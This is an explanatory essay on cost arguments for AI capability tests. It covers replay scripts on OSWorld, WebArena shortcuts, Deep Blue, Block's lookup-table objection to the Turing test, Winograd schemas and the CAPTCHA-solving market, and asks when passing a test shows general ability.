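# Cost arguments for capability tests: when passing a test shows general ability

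## The argument that narrow solutions cost more

A capability test is a set of tasks that researchers give to an AI system to find out what it can do. Most designers of such tests hope that a high score is a sign of general ability, so that a system that does well could also handle tasks that aren't on the test. But an engineer who knows what is in a test can often build a system that passes it and is useful for nothing else. According to the cost argument, this single-purpose system would cost more than a general one, so anyone who passes has probably built the general system. People have made versions of this argument about chess, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, robot competitions and, more recently, tests for dangerous skills in biology and hacking.

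Results on OSWorld, a test in which an AI system has to operate a desktop computer, show why designers need some such argument. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, with a script of about one megabyte. The model chose its clicks and keystrokes based on the contents of the screen and completed 70.6% of the tasks. The script replayed clicks and keystrokes recorded from the model's successful runs, one run per task, with no input from the screen. It completed 71.1%. On MobileWorld, a similar test on phones, the script's lead was larger, 41.5% to 32.7%.

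Those scores don't reveal that the script is replaying stored answers. OSWorld returns every task to the same starting state, so the same actions lead to the same result, apart from occasional glitches, and a stored answer gets the same score as a worked-out one. The difference appeared only when the researchers changed the conditions. Their own test, DigiWorld, varies the data in each phone app, its visual theme and the screen where the task begins, which gives more than 3.2 million configurations. On DigiWorld, the model completed 45.7% of the tasks and the script completed 6.9%.

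A recording can beat the model it came from because the model gets several tries at making it. If the model completes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3 and k = 5 that is about 83%, and a recorded success succeeds on every replay. D'Oro and colleagues prove more generally that, on a test with fixed starting states and no randomness, the script's expected score equals the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k tries. Given enough tries, any model with some chance of completing each task will yield a script with a nearly perfect score.

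The frontier model here is a general solution because it can handle many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not foresee. The script is a narrow, or special-purpose, solution. Its makers built it for one test, and its success does not carry over to others. Replaying a recording is a shortcut, a way to pass without the ability the designers wanted to measure.

Test designers usually guard against shortcuts with a private set, a group of test tasks that they withhold from developers and use for the official scores. The tasks have to be hidden from the developers as well as the system. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses the term developer-aware generalization for success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. An engineer who has studied a type of puzzle can work out a general solution and write it as a program. The program can then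 solve puzzles it has never processed, but the engineer did the generalizing. Chollet argues that anyone can produce this kind of skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, and the cost argument concerns how much that costs.

### The break-even number

Development cost covers the labour, data, training and hardware needed to build or prepare a system before the test. Run cost covers operating the system during the test, and testers often give it in dollars per task.

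Suppose a test has n distinct tasks. On the general route, the builder pays a development cost G once and a run cost g for each task. On the narrow route, the builder makes a separate solution for every task, at s apiece, running included. Then

general route: G + n·g

narrow route: n·s

and the two bills are equal when n = G/(s − g). This is the break-even number. Above it the general solution is cheaper, provided that s is larger than g; if it isn't, the narrow route wins at any length of test.

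If G = $1,000,000, g = $100 and s = $20,000, the formula gives 50.3, so the general route becomes cheaper at the 51st task. With 50 tasks, the general route costs $1,005,000 and the narrow route costs $1,000,000. With 51, they cost $1,005,100 and $1,020,000. A designer who believed these figures could put a few hundred tasks in the test and feel confident that narrow solutions would cost more.

A similar calculation has driven engineering decisions. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, retell how the calculator company Busicom ordered twelve chips from Intel in 1969. Designing a chip was very expensive, so Intel designed a single programmable one, the 4004, which could do all twelve jobs for Busicom and many others for other customers. In the terms above, G was high, g was low and n kept growing. Church and Alonso see the same economics in foundation models, large models that a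 company trains once and customers adapt to many uses.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that s is constant, so that the two-hundredth task costs the narrow builder as much as the first. That is true only if the tasks have nothing in common. If they share structure, the builder might spend $200,000 on a toolkit and then $500 on each task, for a total of $200,000 + $500·n. This equals the general route's cost of $1,000,000 + $100·n when n = 800,000/400, or 2,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the shared structure cuts the narrow route's cost from $20 million to $700,000, below the general route's $1.1 million, even though the test is no shorter or easier.

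Tasks in a test often resemble one another, so a narrow solution can need far fewer handwritten parts than there are tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. Its designers generated many of them from common templates, and when Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) kept one task per template, they had a subset of 197. *SteP* (2023) describes an agent (a model that takes actions as well as producing text) that completes web tasks by combining policies from a library, each covering one kind of job. *Agent Workflow Memory*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that human experts wrote 14 workflows for SteP with WebArena in mind, and that it completed 33.0% of the tasks. The agent that Wang and colleagues built was not tailored to WebArena and wrote its own workflows as it worked. It reached a similar score, 35.5% on the full test.

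A second mistake is to let n count questions rather than kinds of question. In the cost argument, a test with ten thousand questions of one kind has an n close to 1. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) calculated a break-even point from actual prices in *AI Agents That Matter*. They tuned a system for HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles. With the model Llama-3-70B, tuning cost about $3.84, against three cents for a standard preparation, and it cut the price of 100 questions from about 66 cents to 37. After 1,350 questions, the tuned version was cheaper overall. The specialized system recovered its up-front cost because the questions were all of the same kind. Torres Montoya (2018) writes in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* that a narrow solution can be more efficient while the problem stays within a certain scope, and a general one can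 be more efficient when the environments are very many or unpredictable.

### Four claims under one name

"A narrow solution would cost too much" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the cost model, the claim is that a narrow solution costs more than a general one. To support this claim, a designer needs to estimate both costs and give a reason to think that the test lies above the break-even number.

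A designer may mean instead that the narrow solution costs more than passing is worth, whatever a general system would cost. If the narrow route costs $700,000 and the prize is $100,000, nobody will take it for the money, even if the general route would cost $1 billion. The claim is risky because a pass is usually worth more than the prize. Dhrystone, a small program for measuring the speed of computer processors, had no prize at all, but a good score helped sell machines. Church and Alonso quote the engineer John Mashey's recollection that marketing staff at the chip makers kept asking for an extra instruction that would do Dhrystone "really well".

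Other rules cap what an entrant may spend during the run. These caps are useful because many systems improve if they can retry. Kapoor and colleagues cite the program-writing system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. They also re-ran several agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An elaborate agent named LATS scored 88.0% at a total cost of $134.50, while retrying GPT-4 with a little more randomness each time scored 93.2% for $2.45. A cap such as the $4 per task that the developers of the programming agent SWE-Agent set for themselves limits spending on retries. But it doesn't limit development spending, and narrow solutions tend to be cheap to run. Replaying a recording, for example, costs almost nothing. A strict cap may therefore exclude a general system but admit a script.

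The fourth claim, which is about length rather than money, is that the narrow program would be longer than the general one. A lookup table needs an entry for every task, whereas a general program stays the same size however many tasks there are. This argument has some force for DigiWorld, where a script covering 3.2 million configurations at three kilobytes per recording would fill almost ten gigabytes. The claim is plainly false for OSWorld, where one megabyte was enough for the narrow program and the frontier model is vastly bigger. Length is also a poor guide to cost, because a short program may take years to find, while a computer can fill a long table overnight.

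### When someone has already paid for the general model

The cost model counts all of G as a cost of passing the test, which fits a builder who starts from nothing. But most entrants now start from a general model that a company has trained for other customers, and they pay only to use it. On the figures above, a test of 51 tasks costs such an entrant $5,100, while 51 separate narrow solutions cost $1,020,000. Even with the toolkit, narrow solutions cost $200,000 + $500·n, which is more than $100·n for any number of tasks. Break-even therefore comes at the first task instead of the 51st or the 2,000th.

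This makes the comparative claim look very strong, but only where the rented model can do the tasks. It can often do many of them. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and different test from WebArena, two general coding agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. For the other 38%, renting was not enough, and an entrant again has to choose between improving the general system and building something specific to the test.

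The same rented model also makes the narrow route cheaper, which the cost argument tends to leave out. An estimate of s based on engineers' salaries is out of date once a model can produce the narrow solution, as happened with the OSWorld script. Suppose a run costs $100 and the model completes a given task half the time. Recording a successful run then takes two tries on average, or $200. Using the model costs $100 on every attempt, and half the attempts fail. Anyone who expects to take the test three times or more saves money with the script and gets a better score. The general model has to exist first, so the script can't replace it overall, but the narrow route is now cheaper for the entrant.

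Prices also change, so a cost argument stated only in dollars can stop holding even if the test stays the same. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their comparisons in April 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the newest version cost $10. They recommend that testers report token counts alongside dollars so that later readers can recalculate the costs.

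### What a pass is worth as evidence

The cost argument is best put as a matter of probability, since a narrow entrant could always turn up with more money than the designer expected. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is general after it has passed:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general entrants ÷ pass rate of narrow entrants)

Suppose that 20 of 100 entrants are general and 80 are narrow, so the odds that an entrant is general are 1:4 before the test. If 80% of the general entrants and 5% of the narrow ones pass, 16 general and 4 narrow systems pass, and the odds that a passing system is general are 4:1. Now suppose that it becomes cheaper to build a narrow system that can pass, and 40% of the narrow entrants do. Then 32 narrow systems pass along with the same 16 general ones, and the odds fall to 1:2. A pass is now more likely to come from a narrow system, although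 general systems are just as good at the test as before.

A high price may make narrow builders run out of money and fail, which lowers their pass rate, or keep them from entering, which changes the odds before the test. If the price kept away three in four of the narrow entrants in the first example, there would be 20 of each kind, and a pass would give odds of 16:1. Both effects depend on the price, the narrow builders' budgets, and how badly they want to pass.

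In the figures from D'Oro and colleagues, the script and the model succeed on OSWorld tasks at about the same rate (71.1% and 70.6%), so under the formula a success barely changes the odds. On DigiWorld, the model succeeds 45.7% of the time and the script 6.9%, so a single success multiplies the odds in favour of the model by about 6.6. Multiplying by 6.6 again for each further success would overstate the evidence because, as the same researchers point out, results on tasks within one app tend to be correlated.

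General systems sometimes do far worse than narrow ones on a test. *AgentSLABench* (2026) compares agents on five tasks with declared limits on computing resources. Agents built for a particular task reached 100% on three of the five, while three general baselines scored zero on four of the five, including retail decisions and travel. Among the systems compared, a pass on any of those four tasks would therefore have shown that the system was a specialist. The baselines were simple prompting methods, however, and stronger general agents might well do better.

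Dividing entrants into two camps is a simplification, because many real entrants are a mix. The agent that Wang and colleagues built ran on GPT-4, a general model, but it also learned routines from the WebArena tasks while taking the test. For mixed entrants, the useful question is how much of the score would carry over to a different test.

### Limited resources, closed tests and withheld tasks

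The cost model assumes that a general system is possible on a finite budget. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, first questions this, because a system with limited resources has to choose which tasks to spend them on and so seems bound to specialize. He resolves the problem by defining generality relative to difficulty. A fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and need not solve anything harder. If ψ(h) is the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, its capability C is the area under that curve. Its spread is √(2m − C²), where m is the integral of h·ψ(h), and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond has C = 10, m = 50 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. One that solves half the tasks at every level up to 20 has the same capability, but m = 100, the spread is 10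 and the generality is 0.1.

If difficulty tracks the resources that a task requires, then G depends on how difficult the tasks are. Generality may take few resources over easy tasks and prohibitively many over hard ones, so a designer who claims that the general route takes fewer resources should say up to what difficulty. The definition also gives a reason to look at how scores vary across tasks, as well as at their average. Hernández-Orallo compares two systems that both average 80% on five tasks. One scores between 75% and 85% on each, while the other scores 100% on four and zero on the fifth. The second looks like a specialist unless the fifth task is much harder than the others, so the measure needs to account for difficulty.

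In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues make the more basic objection that no benchmark can stand for general ability. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything but has only a few arbitrary rooms. They argue that benchmarks are put together in much the same way. The tasks in GLUE, a test of language understanding, came from an informal survey of colleagues. They also write that "a large closed problem is not an open problem". ImageNet has over 14 million pictures in more than 10,000 classes, but it is still a finite collection from a certain time and culture.

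The objection is right about scope. Adding tasks to a test makes a narrow solution cost more to build, but it doesn't make the test representative of tasks unlike any in it. The objection is weaker against using a pass to infer what kind of system passed. An arbitrary collection of tasks can still separate general systems from narrow ones, as long as the narrow ones could not be prepared for it in advance. The designer can then make only modest claims about how far the ability extends.

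Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general the ability a test is meant to measure, the more its withheld material should differ from what developers have seen. In 2024 they sorted 17 agent benchmarks by how general an ability each seemed meant to measure, and counted how many withheld, or planned to withhold, the kind of material the rule calls for.

| Generality claimed | What to withhold | Benchmarks that did so |
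|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Their case study was WebArena. SteP led its public leaderboard at the time with 35.8%, and its method included storing facts about the sites, such as that adding "/user/" and a username to Reddit's address opens that user's profile. Kapoor and colleagues fault WebArena for having no withheld tasks. They do not blame SteP's developers, who had set out to combine policies for tasks known in advance. On unfamiliar websites none of the stored policies would work, and the score would drop sharply. In the cost model, withholding whole tasks means the narrow builder can no longer spend s on each task on a list and has to prepare for every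 task that might come up, which can cost more than G by any margin.

Another approach keeps the tasks public but doesn't allow agents to be adapted to them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests each version of an agent in every environment without changing it. It cites Exgentic as its closest precedent, a study in which Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models across six benchmarks without customizing anything for a particular one. This rule restricts the people who assemble the agents, but it doesn't prevent a company from training its model on the same benchmarks beforehand.

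## Chess and the Turing test: two early versions of the argument

Chollet recounts that many people in the 1970s thought playing chess well took the whole range of rational thought, so chess looked like a test that only a general intelligence could pass. As an example, he cites a passage from *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973) in which Allen Newell, a psychologist and AI pioneer, listed what goes into the game, including reasoning and search, perception and memory, planning, evaluation, and several kinds of learning, from adjustments during play to the study of books.

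Newell was describing human players, though, and made no prediction about machines. He complained that psychologists were running many small experiments whose results would never add up. One remedy he proposed was to pick a single complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. He answered the objection that chess leaves out many important mental activities by saying that "no task is universal". He also suggested building one program that could do all of the psychologists' small tasks, or take a standard intelligence test. That program would have faced many kinds of task, whereas a chess match contains only one, however many games are played.

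The same paper gives a good reason to doubt that a win at chess would show general ability. Newell warned that people can use radically different methods for the same task, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the payoff. An experimenter has to find out which method produced a result before interpreting it. The cost argument for chess omits this step. It assumes that a machine would need the method people use, and concludes that a machine champion could apply its planning and learning to other tasks.

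Some writers on chess machines were more careful. A 1990 Scientific American article allowed that a machine's success could mean either that thinking can be modelled or that chess doesn't involve thinking.

### How Deep Blue won

On 11 May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the engineer who designed the chips, describes them in detail. Deep Blue used a method that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had outlined in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on to a set depth, and uses a formula to score the positions at that depth. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, until it has a score for each move it could make now. It can skip much of this work, because once it finds one reply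 that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. If the program looks at the best moves first, this lets it search roughly twice as deep.

Deep Blue had 30 processors, which controlled 480 custom chess chips. In a search 12 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 handled the next four, and the chips handled the last four. The search reached about 40 plies along lines where one side had to respond to threats. Deep Blue examined positions at a sustained rate of 200 million per second, while Kasparov could examine about three per second, according to the American Physical Society (APS).

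The chips were fast because they did nothing but chess. A general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one position. Each chip processed 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so it did the work of a general-purpose computer that runs 100 billion instructions per second.

IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, attributes the victory to brute force. Hsu's account gives chess knowledge a larger role. In the 1996 match, Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then found its weaknesses and won the last two easily. The team decided that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, they put as much chess knowledge on the chip as they could and treated speed as secondary. They also made the weight of each feature of a position adjustable and changed the weights between games. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, helped improve the machine's chess knowledge. Much of the learning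 and analysis on Newell's list therefore went into the match, but the engineers and Benjamin supplied it.

The narrow route took a long time. Hsu's move-generator design had gone through three earlier machines since 1986, the chip for the 1996 match took three years to develop, and the project had a team of three in the early 1990s. But the engineers had reason to expect that more speed would improve play. By the late 1970s, the program Chess 4.5 had shown that speed might be more fruitful than copying human thought, and faster machines kept reaching the top after that.

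Chess has short, fixed rules, and a program can list every legal move. This allowed shortcuts that further reduced the computation needed. For example, a program can continue searching past its depth limit but consider only captures. According to an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program that did this played as well as one that didn't but searched four plies deeper. The extra search of captures multiplies the number of positions examined by two to four, while four extra plies multiply it by up to a thousand.

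In 1997 no one could estimate G, the development cost of the general route, because no one knew how to build a machine that perceives, plans and learns as a chess player does. The claim that a narrow champion would cost more than a general one rested only on the example of human players. Meanwhile, the narrow route was getting cheaper. Hsu thought in 1999 that a redesigned chip might let a desktop computer, or even a laptop, beat the world champion.

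### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a man, Jones, who does well against two grandmasters with almost no effort. Jones plays them at the same time, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius.

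Block's main target was the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The test looks much harder to prepare for than chess, because the judge may bring up anything.

Block answered by describing a machine that stores every sensible conversation in advance. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only finitely many strings of sentences, so a very large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. A simpler version is a tree that stores one good reply to each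 possible remark at each point. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

Such a machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of every joke and clever answer in advance. It is an extreme case of a narrow solution, since its makers have to foresee every conversation it will ever have.

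Block also gives a rough figure for its size. He assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a number he calls utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's test uses 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He doesn't regard this as a problem, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it.

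The table's size matters to anyone who uses the test as evidence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the table is logically possible but argues that no physical machine could contain it.

He starts with what a judge can infer from a sample. Suppose the judge draws k lines of questioning at random from all possible ones, and the system responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible lines, the chance of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10^27 for k = 1,000. A long run of good replies is therefore strong evidence that the system can handle at least half of all possible lines, including ones the judge never tried. If the system works from a table, the table has to cover at least that many lines.

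English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess most letters from what comes before. The number of plausible texts therefore roughly doubles with each added character, so there are about 2^500, or 3 × 10^150, plausible texts of 500 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need about 3 × 10^70 universes.

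Only the judge's characters add branches to the tree, since it stores one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of a 500-character conversation, there are 2^250 branches, or about 2 × 10^75, and there are enough atoms to store the table after all. If the conversation is twice as long, there are again too few.

Shieber relies on physicists' estimates of how many bits the universe can hold, not on atoms. He takes the base-2 logarithm of these estimates to find how much text is needed to exceed them. The times below use his figure of 200 spoken words a minute, at five characters a word.

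| Basis of the estimate | Bits the universe can hold | Characters needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct quantum states | 10^90 | about 300 | 18 seconds |
| Holographic principle, which limits storage by surface area | 10^120 | about 400 | 24 seconds |
| One bit in every smallest possible region, rounded up | 10^200 | about 660 | 40 seconds |
| The same, raised by 1,000 orders of magnitude | 10^1200 | about 4,000 | 4 minutes |

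The result hardly depends on the physics, because multiplying the storage by ten adds only three or four characters. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might let the table fit inside a human head, but the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) later worked out the limit from the radius and information density of a machine's storage.

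This rules out lookup tables about as securely as any cost argument can, since no amount of resources would be enough to build one. A system that keeps giving sensible replies to unrestricted questions must be producing them from something far more compact than a list. Shieber adds that this defeats only Block's objection and that some other argument against the test might succeed. It also leaves open how general such a system is. Deep Blue was compact too, because it worked out its moves by search instead of storing a table of every possible game, but it was useless for anything except chess.

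### Cheaper ways to seem human

The table probably needs more storage than any other shortcut anyone has proposed, so ruling it out leaves plenty of others. Block had already described one, which combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with various tricks. His table gives a sensible reply every time, but people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, and some would complain through much of a long test. The smaller set could therefore be enough for a machine that only has to do as well as most people.

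The tricks he had in mind came from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitates a psychiatrist and can be written in about 200 lines of BASIC. ELIZA looks for key words and replies to the highest-ranked one it finds. For example, "My father is afraid of everybody" gets one of the replies for "father", such as a question about what else comes to mind. It also swaps "you" and "I" to turn a statement into a question. If it finds no key word, it may return to something the user said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but people who set out to explore what ELIZA could do were rarely fooled for long.

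Shieber's statistics offer little protection against programs like this, because they require questions drawn at random from everything a judge could type. Real judges exchange greetings and make small talk, which a builder can prepare for. Shieber points out that if a questioner keeps to topics the system handles well, the transcript will look like a pass to outsiders but won't be evidence of general ability.

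The Loebner Prize, a competition modelled on the Turing test, made preparation easier still by restricting the topics of conversation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, report that the prize's most successful entrants concentrated on faking human fallibility. Even in an unrestricted test, a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and may benefit from adding typing errors. In at least one Turing test, judges also mistook a human for a machine, and one judge explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, concluded that the first Loebner competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

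In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to rule out such tricks. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so counting which words usually occur together shouldn't help, and a system seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers. The test also has no judge, so a system can't do well by changing the subject.

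Systems beat the challenge in less than a decade. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues report that several had scored above 90% by 2019. These were large language models that developers had trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and then on questions of the same type as the test. The original collection had fewer than 300 questions, but researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 for a rival collection, WinoGrande. Levesque had made each question hard to answer by a trick, but practice questions could be bought cheaply in bulk. The systems that passed were partly general and partly specialized for this type of question.

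Language models have since passed the Turing test as well. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran two randomized, controlled experiments. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then decided which was the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, another general model from OpenAI, 21% of the time.

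Both models that passed were told to play a shy young person who uses slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when it had no character to play, and GPT-4o had none either. In these results, a verdict of "human" multiplies the odds that the machine is GPT-4.5 in character, rather than ELIZA, by 73/23, or about 3.2. For GPT-4o against ELIZA, the ratio is 21/23, so the same verdict is very slight evidence for ELIZA, although GPT-4o can do far more.

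The systems that passed were general ones, as the cost argument predicts. But their developers had already made them general for other reasons, and they went from failing to passing when given a paragraph of instructions on how to seem human. The experiment is good evidence that a small keyword program can't match a language model playing a human in a five-minute conversation. It provides little evidence of what a more determined builder of narrow systems could do, because the only narrow system tested was ELIZA, which was nearly sixty years old.

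In both chess and conversation, people had judged how hard the narrow route would be by looking at how humans do the task. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests assume the person taking them isn't just a collection of algorithms, each designed for one type of question. That assumption is safe for people. Someone who wants to become a chess champion can't examine 200 million positions a second, and has to rely on the same memory, planning and capacity to learn that they use for everything else. The limits of human brains make the general route the only practical one for people, but IBM's engineers were working with silicon, which doesn't have the same limits.

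## CAPTCHAs: a test whose shortcuts have a market price

A CAPTCHA is a Turing test judged by a computer instead of a person. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and in the classic version a website's visitor has to type a distorted word. Websites needed CAPTCHAs because programs were posing as people. In November 1999, the site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own schools. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Other programs were opening thousands of free Yahoo email accounts a minute.

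The theory comes from *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), which defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a program will always fail, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that passes, so they borrow a method from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that a problem such as factoring very large numbers is hard, and prove that anyone who breaks the code could also solve that problem. Von Ahn and colleagues do the same with an unsolved problem in AI.

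If the AI problem is useful, they argue, the result is "a win-win situation", because either the test keeps programs out or someone beats it and has solved that problem. They expected even malicious programmers to advance AI this way.

The second half of this is a cost argument. Someone who wants a thousand email accounts will pass the test in the cheapest way available, so AI research benefits only if that way is to develop an ability that is useful elsewhere. The unstated premise is that no narrow solver costs less than the general ability.

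The proofs don't establish that premise. In one of the proposed tests, a program sees two pictures and must decide whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Von Ahn and colleagues show how to turn a program that passes with probability η into one that finds the original of a distorted picture among N candidates. The new program compares the distorted picture with every candidate and picks at random among those it judges to match. It is right with probability at least η/(1 + 2N(1 − η)). For 1,000 candidates and a 99% pass rate, that guarantees about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Passing therefore shows some ability to match distorted pictures to their originals, but only for the pictures and distortions used in the test.

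Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read words distorted in other ways. They ask researchers to "strive for solutions that generalize", but spammers had no reason to do so.

Two of their rules also made narrow solutions easier to build. A computer must generate both the puzzles and their answers, and the code and any database must be public. The second rule stops a designer from relying on a secret that an attacker could steal and use to pass without any advance in AI. But together the rules give anyone building a solver an almost unlimited supply of practice questions, which a private test set is meant to prevent.

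### The first programs to pass

Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed about seven overlapping words and asked for three of them. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik (2003) describe programs that compared the outlines of shapes and passed EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and Gimpy 33% of the time. On their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, they say the same basic ideas had worked for recognizing handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects, and for finding people in images.

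This looked like the win-win outcome. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) reports that Blum was delighted, particularly because the technique was so general. Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, was pleased as an academic but said that from Yahoo's point of view there was more work to do.

The test was easier than the AI problem it was based on, though. EZ-Gimpy used only 561 words, so a program could discard any other string of letters. The words were also flat, with none of the changes in viewpoint and lighting that make real objects hard to recognize. Robinson points out that a public database can likewise make a picture-naming test far easier than the AI problem it came from. Two other researchers, Henry Baird and Monica Chew, had already found an easier method for EZ-Gimpy. They modified ordinary text-reading software to pass about one time in five, so anyone who could keep trying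 would be likely to get through.

Mori and Malik used a general method because they were vision researchers and wanted one. They already had much of it, since Malik and a former student had developed the shape-matching technique for other purposes.

### A dollar per thousand

Spammers found it cheaper to pay people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (*Re: CAPTCHAs*, 2010) studied this market by buying answers from eight services and signing up as workers at two. Retail prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. Typical wages had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to $0.75 in 2010, and some workers earned $0.50. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most of the services were right 86 to 89% of the time.

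Software had trouble competing with people. One specialized program solved 30% of the puzzles that reCaptcha, a popular CAPTCHA provider, used in early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90%. ReCaptcha then changed its puzzles again, and nobody updated the program.

Motoyama and colleagues calculate when an automated solver becomes cheaper than human workers. In their example, the solver costs $10,000 to develop and is right 30% of the time, while workers cost $0.50 per thousand answers. The same $10,000 buys 20 million human answers, so the software has to make more than 65 million attempts before it becomes cheaper. A website can change its puzzles long before that. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automated solvers and found them "a big waste of time".

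In this market the narrow solution cost more than the general one, as the cost argument requires, but the general solution was a person. Workers could switch to a new kind of puzzle at no development cost to the customer, whereas each program handled only one kind. In December 2009, Microsoft introduced a test on one of its sites that asked visitors to pick out the cats from a set of cat and dog photographs. Within five weeks, a solving service was offering answers at $4 per thousand, double its usual price, and it got 46.5% of the researchers' version right. An account opened by a bot was therefore no evidence of machine intelligence, because the bot's owner might have paid someone a tenth of a cent to solve the test.

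### Deterring abuse and measuring ability

A CAPTCHA can still be useful when anyone can buy the answers. Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer earns about $0.00001 per message. If solving a thousand puzzles costs $1, a new email account costs a tenth of a cent, and the spammer recovers that cost after 100 messages. If the provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses half the cost, but if the account lasts for 1,000, the spammer earns ten times the cost. Whether the CAPTCHA deters spam therefore depends on what else the provider does.

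The journalist Brian Krebs argued on Krebs on Security (2012) that CAPTCHAs would remain an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. CAPTCHAs can't keep out a spammer who is willing to pay, as Motoyama and colleagues agree, since a million answers cost as little as $1,000. But they argue that the price still excludes anyone whose scheme earns less than the answers cost, and gives a site time to apply more expensive checks. Google, for instance, had begun to require a text-message check after suspicious sign-ups. The researchers heard that Gmail accounts, which used to sell for $8 per thousand, had become hard to buy at any price.

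A test works as a deterrent if every way of passing it costs more than access is worth. It measures general ability only if using that ability is the cheapest way to pass, or at least if nobody uses the other ways. CAPTCHAs on low-value sites in 2010 met the first condition but not the second. The evidence therefore supports the claim that passing costs more than it is worth, but gives little indication of whether a machine that passes has general ability.

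### From image grids to general agents

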